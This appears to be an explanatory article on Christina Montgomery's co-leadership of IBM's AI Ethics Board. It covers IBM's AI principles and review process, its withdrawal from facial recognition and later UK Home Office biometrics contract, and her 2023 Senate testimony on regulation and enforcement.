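# Christina Montgomery and the IBM AI Ethics Board

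## IBM's AI principles and the founding of its ethics board, 2015 to 2019

Christina Montgomery is a lawyer who rose to become IBM's chief privacy officer. She co-chaired the company's AI Ethics Board from 2019 until she left for General Motors in May 2025. The board is a committee of senior IBM staff that governs the ethics of the company's AI and can reject proposed uses of it. IBM sells AI to other organisations for use in their operations and services, so the board's decisions can affect people who never deal with IBM.

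Montgomery's work bears on the open question in AI policy of whether a company can hold itself to account. The rules, roles and reviews by which a company controls its own AI are usually called internal governance, as opposed to control by law or by outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) defines such a board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior" and describes the subject as understudied. It also gives the discouraging example of Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police. Axon effectively discontinued its ethics board in 2022, after three years, having bypassed the board over a product for schools.

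In Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), rights activists argued that companies should not make ethical decisions about AI alone, because an in-house committee cannot be truly independent and competition limits how much it will disclose. IBM's board is a reasonable test of that objection because it has lasted more than twice as long as Axon's, and Montgomery and her co-chair have both discussed it publicly.

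Montgomery came to the job through IBM's law department. According to Worth's *Christina Montgomery*, she joined in 1994 as an attorney supporting the sales business, and later negotiated outsourcing agreements and advised on security services. From 2013 to 2015 she supported the company's cybersecurity teams, including on legislation and regulation. She was managing attorney of the department until 2018, and spent more than four years as secretary to IBM's board of directors. Then she became chief privacy officer, responsible for privacy policy and compliance worldwide. None of these posts involved building AI, but they gave her experience with contracts, regulators and directors, which is useful for setting rules that a company will follow.

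### Rossi's group and the promise of a board

Francesca Rossi, a professor of computer science at the University of Padua, brought technical expertise to the partnership. In 2015 she took a sabbatical at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she was the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows from the sciences, humanities and arts. The others asked her what AI would do to society rather than about her latest theorem, she recalled in Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022). She moved to IBM because a company with a large research arm, unlike a university, would let her influence how people used the technology in practice.

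IBM made her its AI ethics global leader in 2015, one of the first such posts in the industry by the account of IBM (2024). She began by convening 40 colleagues to explore the subject, as Green and Lim (2021), in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, report from their study of the company for the World Economic Forum. The group's work led to a paper that IBM published in September 2016 under the name of Guruduth Banavar, its chief science officer for cognitive computing. ("Cognitive" was IBM's preferred word for AI at the time.)

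Banavar's *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* outlined much of what the board later did. It proposed that an ethics advisor assess each product as part of ordinary product management, that teams field-test for ethical problems before wide release, and that users have a continuing way to report such problems afterwards. It also proposed company guidelines to keep IBM from knowingly taking on business that would harm society. The paper closed with five commitments. The first was a "Cognitive Ethics Board" inside the company, which would "discuss, advise and guide" efforts to build and use AI ethically. The others were a company-wide curriculum on AI ethics, a multidisciplinary research program, participation in outside initiatives on the subject, and regular IBM-hosted meetings with academics, policymakers, campaigners and business leaders.

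In 2016 IBM promised an advisory body that would discuss, advise and guide, but would have no power to stop anything. That authority came later. In *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini (2021) summarises the World Economic Forum's case study and gives the same commitment with the words "eventually govern" added in parentheses, which do not appear in Banavar's text. Ganapini discloses that she was working with a research team led by Rossi.

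IBM set out principles for AI before it founded its ethics board. On 17 January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then its chief executive, presented three at the World Economic Forum in Davos: AI should serve people and not replace them (purpose), its makers should be clear about how they trained it and on what data (transparency), and companies should prepare workers to use it (skills). "The human needs to remain in control of the system," she said, as TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) reported. IBM's own statement, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, also predicted that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". It did not mention a board, or anyone who would check whether products met the principles.

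### The Principles for Trust and Transparency

IBM revised its principles in May 2018 and issued them as the Principles for Trust and Transparency. Skills, which had been a separate principle at Davos, now came under purpose. Data ownership, previously one item under transparency, became a separate principle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably explains some of these changes. It was the largest change in data privacy law in two decades and took effect that month, and IBM's *2018 Corporate Responsibility Report* describes years of preparation for it.

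The first principle is that "the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence", which IBM spelled out as "augment – not replace". It would favour a hiring tool that gives a recruiter better information over one that rejects applicants unaided. Jon Lester, an IBM vice president for human resources technology, took roughly this position when he joined the board in 2024. He wanted AI to inform decisions about staff, while "humans will continue to make decisions about humans", as IBM quoted him. The 2018 text is looser. The detailed points beneath the principle concern education, retraining and IBM's opposition to taxing automation, and none of them rules out a particular kind of product, such as a fully automated system.

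The second principle, "Data and insights belong to their creator," is written with much more legal precision. IBM promised not to use a client's data without the client's agreement, and then only for the purposes described in that agreement. Without a bank's consent, for example, IBM could not use the bank's transaction records to train a product for its rivals. IBM also ruled out "backdoors" in its products for any government agency, and said it would not hand over source code or encryption keys to give an agency access to client data. It said it would go to court to challenge requests that bypassed local law and orders forbidding it to tell the client. "Creator" here means IBM's client. If a hospital uploads patient records, the principle protects the hospital's claim to them against IBM, while the patients have to rely on privacy law and the hospital's promises to them.

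The third and most demanding principle is that new technology "must be transparent and explainable". It requires technology companies to be clear about who trains their systems, what data they use and "what went into their algorithm's recommendations". IBM promised to make clear when and why it was applying AI, and where the main data came from. It acknowledged that nobody can fully eliminate bias and promised to keep testing for it. A credit-scoring product would fail this principle if its maker could not account for its training data or explain a score.

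It was unclear whether IBM could keep that promise. Nearly four years later, Rossi told the Carnegie Council that explainability was "still ongoing work". She said a real explanation needs some notion of cause, which is hard to supply with the most successful methods, machine learning and deep learning. There were only partial solutions, such as pointing to similar earlier cases. A doctor, a patient and an auditor would also each need a different explanation of the same result. Under a strict reading, the 2018 principle would have kept IBM from using much of modern AI for any important decision. The company's list of undertakings better fits a milder reading, in which IBM owed people disclosure about purposes, data and training methods, plus as much explanation as the technology allowed.

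IBM offered the principles to other technology companies as a "roadmap" and changed them little for years. A later version, updated to mention IBM's watsonx AI products, has nearly the same wording.

### The pillars of trust and their toolkits

Beneath the principles IBM set five "pillars of trust", which IBM's *Responsible AI* calls "foundational properties for responsible AI". The company's one-line descriptions of them are closer to slogans than definitions. Ganapini's summary and the software that IBM Research built give a better idea of what each one means. Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide on loans:

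| Pillar | What IBM asks of a system | A test for the lending model | Open-source toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can learn the reasons for a decision | Can a loan officer tell a refused applicant which facts led to the refusal? | AI Explainability 360 |
| Fairness | It avoids discrimination and unequal treatment | Do equally creditworthy men and women get loans at the same rate? | AI Fairness 360 |
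| Robustness | It withstands attack | Can an applicant reverse a refusal with a trivial change to the form? | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
| Transparency | Its developers document and disclose how it works | Can the bank look up what data the developers used and how reliable the predictions are? | AI FactSheets 360; Uncertainty Quantification 360 |
| Privacy | It collects only necessary data, and consumers can control the use of that data | Would the model do as well without some of the personal details it takes in? | None among the five |

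Explainability concerns a single decision and the person it affects, while transparency concerns the system as a whole. Ganapini matches toolkits to four of the five pillars but records only a pledge for privacy. Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, reported that IBM had tools for all five, some of them proprietary, but did not name one for privacy.

The toolkits are software that anyone can use for free. AI Explainability 360 has eight algorithms for making models easier to interpret, by Green and Lim's count. AI Fairness 360 has about 70 metrics for measuring bias and ten algorithms for reducing it, and the Ad Council, an American advertising non-profit, has used it to look for bias in television and online advertising. In 2020 IBM gave the fairness, explainability and robustness toolkits to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

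But the developer still has the hardest part of the job, which is deciding which of the 70 metrics matters for a particular bank and its borrowers. A lending model can approve the same share of applicants from two groups and still wrongly refuse more creditworthy people in one of them, so it passes on one measure and fails on another. Rossi told the Carnegie Council that a model with no field for race or gender may still contain other variables that stand in for them, and that no technical tool can fully automate the search for those variables. A toolkit also doesn't oblige anyone to run it or to hold back a product that does badly, so IBM needed people with authority over the product to enforce both.

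### The 2019 mandate

At first the board did not have that authority. Rossi recalled that it was mostly a place where members could discuss AI ethics and learn what other parts of the company were doing. She thought this reasonable, since people first had to work out how AI ethics related to their own operations. One early task was to write a glossary, because staff around the world were using the same terms with different meanings. After a while the members concluded that they needed "a much more powerful board" whose decisions the business would adopt, and IBM restructured it.

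This history explains why sources disagree about when the board was founded. Reuters reported that IBM set up its ethics committee in 2018, while IBM says that it formed the board in 2019. Jesus Mantas, a board member, gave some support to the earlier date when he traced the board's influence to work with the World Economic Forum in 2018. Rossi did not date the restructuring, but IBM writes that the board "received its mandate in 2019", and Ganapini writes that Montgomery and Rossi were co-chairs from that year. Most likely, a forum for discussion existed by 2018 and became a decision-making body in 2019. The later year is the better founding date because the board is worth studying for its power to make decisions.

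Sources also differ on Montgomery's title. Worth's profile and a biography from Tapestry Networks, which runs networks for corporate leaders, call her the board's chair. Reuters and IBM's five-year review of the board call her co-chair, and Montgomery said in a podcast interview that Podchaser transcribed that she co-chaired it. "Chair" is a biographer's shorthand that leaves out Rossi, whom IBM's profile *Francesca Rossi* credits with forming the board.

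The board's joint leadership was tied to the two offices as much as to the two women who held them. IBM (2020) described a board under its chief privacy officer and its AI ethics global leader that "reports to the highest level of the company". Rossi described the arrangement as "privacy and ethics together". An AI researcher could judge what a system could do and where it might fail. The reason for including a privacy lawyer was probably practical. IBM had had a chief privacy officer since 2000, and its preparations for the GDPR already extended to internal processes, supplier and client relationships, and mandatory staff training worldwide. AI ethics had nothing comparable in 2018, and putting the chief privacy officer in joint charge gave it access to an office with experience in getting a global company to follow rules.

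The other members, about 20 by 2021, headed IBM divisions ranging from research and products to marketing and legal. Rossi stressed that they were senior enough to carry out the board's decisions in their own divisions. IBM had considered a standing panel of outside advisers but decided against it, she said, because it preferred to work with many outside organisations rather than hear from a fixed few. Those organisations could influence IBM's general thinking, but IBM executives still made the decisions on particular client projects, an arrangement that the activists in the Reuters report distrusted.

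## How the board reviewed AI projects and what it refused, 2020 to 2023

Others at IBM looked at a proposal before those executives did. The company's review, which it calls the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment, starts inside the business unit that wants to build or sell the system. Reviewers judge a use case, meaning a specific application of a technology with its own data, users and purpose. They might approve speech-recognition software for captioning meetings but reject the same software for listening in on staff.

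### From the focal point to the board

The first reviewer is a focal point, an employee of the business unit who is trained in AI ethics and has an official role in the process. According to IBM's five-year review of the board, the assessment covers the type of data behind the technology, where it will operate and who will use it. It also covers secondary uses, meaning harmful uses that the makers did not intend but that someone could later find for the system.

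A focal point who thinks a project's risks are manageable can handle them within the unit by setting limits on the project, which IBM calls guardrails. Otherwise the focal point refers the project to the AI Ethics Board. IBM's only published threshold for doing so is "as necessary", which leaves a lot to the judgement of someone whose own unit may want the sale, but who probably knows the product and the client better than anyone on the board.

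The board's 20 or so department leaders then decide. Montgomery and Rossi explained in a 2023 post for IBM that a project office under the chief privacy officer helps to draw up the leaders' agendas and briefs them on industry trends. Montgomery's own staff therefore had some influence over what the board discussed. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps to set the company's tolerance for risk. IBM's descriptions do not cover whether the committee can overturn a decision on a particular project.

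IBM also has an Advocacy Network of volunteers who promote the company's principles within their own teams. Some come from employee groups formed around a shared background or interest, and IBM says they help inform the board's positions. But IBM says the board and the focal points are mainly responsible for reviewing use cases.

Montgomery described the possible outcomes in a 2022 interview for SecurityWeek's *Ethical AI, Possibility or Pipe Dream?* She said IBM treated local law as the minimum and also asked whether it should build something, as well as whether it could. Sometimes the answer was "we simply won't sell it". In other cases IBM might limit who could buy the technology, write restrictions into the contract, or build technical restrictions into the product. Leaving a function out of a product is more reliable than restricting its use by contract, which works only if the customer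 obeys the term or IBM discovers the breach and enforces it.

Montgomery's best-known examples are all refusals, so it is hard to see how the intermediate options worked at IBM. Microsoft has a clearer example of one. Reuters reported that its review panel spent more than two years debating software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, and approved its full release in February 2021 with conditions. Microsoft had to verify the person's consent, and staff trained in company policy had to approve each purchase.

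IBM has not published how many cases the board has heard, how many it has refused, or how its members vote, so outsiders can't tell whether it turns down one project in ten or has turned down only the few that Montgomery has talked about. Google told Reuters more about one of its committees, which voted unanimously in October 2020 against helping a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. The committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve concerns about bias.

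### Refusals during the pandemic

In the most detailed public case, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings, and the board declined. Montgomery told Reuters that the board thought manual checks would be enough, and would intrude less on privacy because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

IBM published its list of review questions in 2024, so there is no evidence that the board used that exact list four years earlier, but the case still illustrates how the questions work. The data would have included images of faces and signs of illness, both of which are sensitive. Reuters did not name the client or the site. If the client was an employer screening workers at the door, the workers could hardly have refused. An employer that kept the labelled faces could also have put them to secondary uses,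 such as recording who arrived late or who had been talking to a union organiser.

Those answers would justify strict guardrails, but they don't quite explain a refusal. The board seems to have refused because there was a simpler alternative. A guard with a thermometer can detect a fever and notice a missing mask without storing anything. The most useful question in this case was whether a less intrusive method would work. That question is not in IBM's 2024 description, although IBM offers the questions there only as examples.

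At an online event in July 2020, Montgomery said that IBM had also added a set of COVID-19 guardrails to its principles, according to the company's later summary. The guardrails required IBM to build privacy and security into its products from the start, and tightly restricted its collection and use of data. The board applied them when it evaluated new projects. Montgomery defended them partly on commercial grounds, arguing that people would not use a technology they did not trust, and that companies would then stop developing it.

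As another example from the same period, she told SecurityWeek that IBM was "not willing to develop technology solutions" that tracked individuals to make sure they stayed in quarantine, and put its effort into a consortium that pooled supercomputers for work such as drug discovery. This is weaker evidence about the board because Montgomery attributed the decision to the company as a whole. She also did not mention a client, and a company gives up less by staying out of a market than by turning away a customer who has already asked.

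The board sometimes took up a technology before a client asked about it. By September 2021 it had begun discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to brains. Montgomery told Reuters that the devices could help impaired people control their movements, but that hackers might one day use them to manipulate thoughts.

### The withdrawal from facial recognition

IBM announced its best-known decision on 8 June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. In a letter to members of Congress, chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He added that the company "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights, according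 to the text in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

IBM told Axios that it would stop marketing, selling and updating its facial recognition products but would support existing clients as needed. It later confirmed that it would also halt all research and development on the technology, as TechRadar's *IBM abandons all facial recognition work over potential for misuse* reported. Krishna's letter, extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020), called for a "national dialogue on whether and how" American police should use facial recognition, not a ban on police use. In a white paper from the period, IBM also argued against banning all facial recognition, as Malay Mail's *IBM turns away from facial recognition business* (2020) noted. It favoured "precision regulation", its term for laws that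 target particular uses according to their risk.

Montgomery told a Senate subcommittee that the board was "central" to the decision, which took account of the technology's risks and the public debate about it (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, 2023). She had already told SecurityWeek that IBM did not think the technology was ready for fair use, and that customers could use it for mass surveillance. This is IBM's own account, and it leaves out what the board recommended and when. It is consistent with an IBM representative's statement to Axios at the time that the company had reached its decisions "over a period of months" and had informed its customers before the letter. By that account, the protests affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

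The reported dates of the fever case don't fit together. Reuters wrote that IBM announced the end of its facial recognition service six months after the board declined the client's request. IBM's letter came in early June 2020, which would put the refusal in early December 2019, before anyone had identified COVID-19. If the request arrived in March or April 2020, the gap was two or three months. Reuters may have been counting to September 2020, when IBM made another public statement on facial recognition, or the interval may be a mistake. A request in spring 2020 would have reached the board while IBM was already deciding whether to drop the whole product line, in which case IBM gave up less by refusing to customise the product than the story suggests.

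In its September statement, IBM urged the US Commerce Department to restrict export sales of facial recognition to repressive governments, Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*. The company's main worry was one-to-many matching, which compares a face with a database of faces to identify someone. Unlocking a phone is a much more limited use, since the phone only checks whether the face matches the one on file. IBM described one-to-many systems as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other human rights abuses.

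Besides controls on the matching software, IBM proposed limits on high-resolution cameras and, for certain governments, on the large-scale computing components that an integrated system needs, according to a longer version of the story in Business Recorder.

### The Home Office contract

On 28 June 2023, six weeks after Montgomery's Senate testimony, IBM's British subsidiary won a contract for the Home Office Biometrics Matcher Platform. The Home Office is the ministry responsible for immigration, passports and policing. The ministry first listed the contract at £65.7 million and later corrected the figure to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. The contract runs for five years and can be extended by up to three more.

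The award notice from the Home Office (2023) divides the project into five stages. Stages 1 and 2 cover police fingerprint searches. Stage 3 brings immigration records and a face-matching algorithm onto the platform, which the notice describes as an "enabler" for facial matching by police. Stage 4 adds other collections, including the Passport Office's, and stage 5 is facial matching for law enforcement. An official will be able to search the stored images for the face in a submitted photograph, so this is one-to-many matching.

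In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, Mark Wilding compared the contract with the 2020 letter and asked campaigners about it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK said that IBM was "willing to step over the body and memory of George Floyd" to get the work. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no application of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it.

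IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the letter. He said that IBM still did not offer general purpose facial recognition, and that the Home Office platform "is not used in mass surveillance". He said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photos, and can't accept video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need.

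Whether IBM broke its promise depends first on what "general purpose" means. IBM used the phrase in its policy paper but, as Biometric Update pointed out, never specifically defined it. If the phrase means a ready-made product for any buyer, IBM kept its word, because it was building a system for one customer. The matching algorithm also does not appear to be IBM's. In the award notice, the matching engine is separate software that the platform integrates, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests names Idemia, a biometrics company, as the supplier of the face algorithm for the new national police service. IBM's job is to provide the computing capacity and the software that routes searches and results.

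That is a narrower promise than most people would have understood from the news in June 2020, when IBM also confirmed an end to research and development. It is also hard to reconcile with the export proposal, in which IBM had argued that computing components were important enough to keep from certain governments. After that, IBM could hardly treat a matching platform as harmless infrastructure. But the proposal was aimed at repressive regimes, and IBM presumably did not consider Britain one of them.

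Idemia's role does not excuse IBM from the rest of the pledge, which also covers other vendors' technology. Whether IBM kept that part depends on whether the police use amounts to mass surveillance. Mufti reasonably distinguished searching for one suspect after a crime from scanning everyone who walks past a camera. His point about video is weaker. In the searches the Home Office describes, police compare images from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media with photographs taken on arrest, so they can search for a face from a video without uploading the video.

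Officers could also photograph someone in the street and check the face on a phone, which again needs no video. The Home Office has said that it has no plans to introduce such checks nationally. But Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* cites police chiefs' meeting papers showing that the Home Office has repeatedly discussed with forces the possibility of introducing them through Strategic Facial Matching, its project for the new police service. IBM's reviewers are supposed to look for secondary uses like this. Police access to passport photographs would be another. The award notice does not give police that access, but a later government would probably find it easier to grant once one platform handled both police and passport photographs.

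Fairness was one of Montgomery's reasons for leaving the market. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested Idemia's algorithm for the Home Office, found settings at which it was highly accurate with no significant variation between demographic groups. That answers much of her concern about the technology, but the Home Office published the result in December 2025, more than two years after IBM signed. People can also make mistakes when using an accurate algorithm. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know they should treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

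IBM probably kept its pledge as worded. Mahmoudi's standard would rule out the contract, but IBM never promised to avoid all one-to-many matching. It had only warned about it and asked for export controls. The critics have a stronger case when they say that IBM returned to a business it had been praised for leaving. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises of June 2020 were easier to check because they barred a type of customer, American police departments, from using their facial recognition. A similar rule covering British police would have excluded stage 5.

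### The platform in 2026

The police service was still at the testing stage in the spring of 2026. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament on 25 March, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that police would test it operationally "in the coming months" and that an evaluation would inform decisions about wider use. The government had committed £26 million to the new national system. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office had expected the new algorithm to be in operation that year.

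The inspectors' November report does not settle whether that happened. They found that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were still relying on the older one at the time of the inspection. The older algorithm comes from Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* described how the National Physical Laboratory had found significant differences in its performance by gender, skin colour and age. Forces use it to search a national database that holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

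The law is also unfinished. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intended to create specific legal powers and duties for police facial recognition and an independent oversight body. In 2020, IBM had called for a public debate about police use to come first, at least in the United States. In Britain, it signed the contract more than two years before the government opened its consultation on such a law.

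No public source shows that the AI Ethics Board reviewed the contract. Mufti's published reply does not mention the board, and IBM's five-year review from November 2024 does not mention the contract or any decision about it. A focal point should have referred a face-matching system for police to the board. If the board did approve it, the lack of video could be one of the technical restrictions Montgomery had described, but it could just as easily be what the Home Office ordered. The Home Office's data protection assessments for Strategic Facial Matching don't help settle this, because Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the ministry could withhold them.

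## Montgomery's public case for internal governance, 2020 to 2025

While the board reviewed projects in private, IBM publicly urged other companies to govern AI in much the same way. In January 2020 Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran its policy group, wrote in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". They wanted every company that provides or owns an AI system to name a lead AI ethics official, who would be responsible for the internal bodies that oversee risk assessments and efforts to reduce harm. They mentioned an AI ethics board only as an example of such a body. They also wanted companies to match their safeguards to the risk, disclose their use of AI, explain its important decisions and test it for bias.

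Hagemann and Leclerc asked less of governments, proposing that they support shared technical standards and help finance places for testing AI. Companies that certified to the standards could earn a "safe harbor", meaning some protection from liability if their systems caused harm. For bias testing, the two preferred such standards to "new and potentially cumbersome" AI rules. They also cited a survey in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, while fewer than 10% supported broad regulation. IBM sponsored the survey, according to MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*.

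### The Senate testimony

Montgomery made this case to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She appeared alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a prominent critic of the industry. In her written statement, she urged Congress to pass rules for AI. She added that companies developing or using AI "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, including a lead AI ethics official and an ethics board "or similar function". She wrote that a company unwilling to state its principles and build the teams to live up to them "has no business in the marketplace".

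So she was asking for law as well as self-government. But the idea that law should compel companies to govern themselves depends on the words in parentheses, which she left out when she delivered a shorter version aloud, according to the hearing record published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*. Her list of rules for Congress did not include an ethics official or a board, which both came under a separate heading about the role of business.

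She also recommended a weaker board to other companies than the one IBM had. She described it as a "centralized clearinghouse for resources" that would help to guide a company's AI strategy, while IBM gives its own board a mission of "governance and decision-making". Another company could follow her advice by setting up a committee that circulates guidance but cannot refuse anything, much like the forum that IBM had found inadequate by 2019.

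In her testimony, Montgomery mainly argued for precision regulation. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for those products depend on what they are for, not on the wrench. She asked Congress to define the high-risk uses and regulate them most strictly, so that a system supporting decisions on credit, housing or jobs would face tougher rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and assess higher-risk systems for bias and other effects. She rejected the call by thousands of people, in a recent open letter, for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested that a pause would give companies time to develop safety standards, she replied, "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause", but agreed that safety protocols should be a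 priority.

Montgomery also told the senators in 2023 that AI systems were "within our control today". In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release.

Senator Mazie Hirono questioned whether rules based on use could work for general-purpose AI. She pointed out that someone could ask the same tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, and she did not see how a regulator would separate the two. Hirono ran out of time before Montgomery could answer. Montgomery later told another senator that generative AI raised new issues that needed study, but that the law should still apply where AI affects people. She gave a better answer in her written statement, which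 proposed requiring developers to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. That rule would apply to the technology whatever its use, so her proposals went a little beyond precision regulation.

### The business argument

In *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*, a talk for IBM's online AI course, Montgomery recalled that she had taken the company's governance work for granted until the hearing. Listening to the senators, she realised, "Not everyone is ready for this." In interviews and talks, most of them between 2022 and 2024, she explained why companies should get ready.

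Her argument starts from the point she had made about the COVID-19 guardrails, that people will not use technology they do not trust. At a Canadian conference in late 2023, she called this "very dangerous to technology companies", according to Canadian Government Executive's *Christina Montgomery, Vice President and Chief Privacy and Trust Officer at IBM*. In Seoul in May 2024, she said that trustworthy technology wins users and that their business speeds up its development, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*.

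Montgomery also told the Senate that if businesses behave irresponsibly with AI, customers "will vote with their wallets", which would mean that good governance pays. On Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast that IBM pays for as advertising, she called trust "a strategic advantage" for the company. In Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (2024), she said the incentives for compliance and for commercial value were "one and the same". For example, a company that knows where its data came from can satisfy a regulator and will probably also get more accurate results.

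She left mostly implicit the last step of her argument, that if companies already have good reasons to govern their everyday AI, the law can concentrate on the uses that could do the most harm. She also favored regulating uses because, in her view, rules written for a particular technology would never keep up with it.

This argument suits IBM better than the industry as a whole. IBM's customers include banks and governments, which can ask a supplier for evidence before they sign a contract. People choosing a free chatbot can't, and many don't seem to mind. Montgomery said of ChatGPT, "It's wrong a lot." She also said that her work on AI governance had been "much more of a push than a pull" until ChatGPT appeared. In that case, people adopted an unreliable product before demand for governance widened. IBM also had a commercial interest in persuading other companies, since it sells software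 and consulting for AI governance.

Another part of her case is about ethics more than profit. She had described to SecurityWeek the question of whether a company should build something, as well as whether it can. That question matters most when the answer costs the company money. If responsible conduct were always profitable, a company could base the decision on sales forecasts and would not need an ethics board. Kevin Townsend, who interviewed her, also raised the difficulty that the ethics that prevail at IBM are IBM's own, and other people may not share them.

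Montgomery advised companies that were starting out to write down their principles, decide what they would and would not use AI for, and assess how well they already managed it. She said they should make someone accountable, whether a chief privacy officer or a chief AI ethics officer, and should not wait for regulation, "because it'll be too late". In an interview with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), Montgomery, who had studied English before she became a lawyer, said that many problems with AI are "socio-technical" and need people from many fields, including human resources.

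### Who would enforce the rules

Montgomery was more specific about enforcement after the hearing, when senators sent her further questions. On 5 June 2023, Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, set out four positions:

- Regulatory agencies with technical expertise should enforce the rules, and people harmed by AI should not get a private right of action, which would let them sue under the new law themselves.
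- Federal law should preempt, or override, state laws that address similar concerns.
- AI does not need a new framework for liability, because for the most part "there is wisdom in the existing body of common law", the law that judges develop case by case.
- AI companies should not get the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

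Her answer on Section 230 went against the interests of some technology companies, but the other three positions would limit how many people and governments could hold a company to account. They are also less accommodating than what she said at the hearing. Hawley had proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, remarked that the duty of care she had suggested fitted a private right of action, she answered, "No, that's exactly right." She may have meant only the duty of care, because she immediately added that a company which discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether or not it used AI. Twenty days later, she rejected the new right in her written answer.

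Her position on a new agency also moved during the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate AI, and she said, "I don't think so," though she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." The two answers are compatible if she wanted existing agencies to act first, which is roughly what she told Senator Chris Coons.

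There is a reasonable case for this approach. Marcus, a critic of the industry, warned Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more, whereas an agency can set rules before anyone is hurt. Montgomery defended consistent rules on Smart Talks with IBM, saying that companies are less likely to comply when compliance is harder and that IBM faced more than 150 comprehensive privacy laws around the world. But agencies need money and authority, and Coons told her that the existing ones lacked both. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would outmaneuver even a new agency if Congress did not give it scientific expertise.

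Suppose IBM's board approves a lending model, an American bank uses it, and it wrongly turns down creditworthy people. Under Montgomery's proposals, the bank could enforce its contract or change supplier. A banking regulator could investigate, and would have an impact assessment to examine. The rejected applicants could still use existing discrimination law, most obviously against the bank, but they would first have to find out that the model was at fault. They would gain no new right to sue IBM, and preemption might remove one their state had given them. They also couldn't find out what the board had considered, because IBM does not publish the board's deliberations.

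There is less accountability if the board approves something harmful but lawful, which is how critics would describe the Home Office contract. A court or regulator would have no grounds to intervene. The board would answer to IBM's senior leaders, and IBM would answer to its customers and the public only for what they found out.

### Objections from outside IBM

In 2021, Jascha Galaski, an advocacy officer at the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, told Reuters that ethics committees might be "better than any other solution" if they became truly transparent and independent. He did not think that was realistic, and he preferred external oversight. IBM, Google and Microsoft told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest and that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible.

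That reply accepts some outside control but does not make the committees any more independent. Montgomery told the Senate that IBM's board holds the company "accountable to our values", which IBM chose itself. When a Futurum Group host asked her in 2024 whether there was a vote, or a way to raise a red flag over a product, she said "absolutely" but went on to talk about privacy by design and testing new techniques. She didn't say who votes or give an example of a product that someone had stopped. According to a biography from the National Association of Corporate Directors, she also served for a time as acting head of IBM's government and regulatory affairs, so one of the ethics board's two leaders was in charge of the company's dealings with lawmakers.

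Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was more concerned about money. When you ask a company to give up profits for the good of society, he told Reuters, it answers, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" He wanted regulation so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. At the Senate hearing, Marcus said that the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us", and cited OpenAI as a warning. He said it had promised to work free of the need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft.

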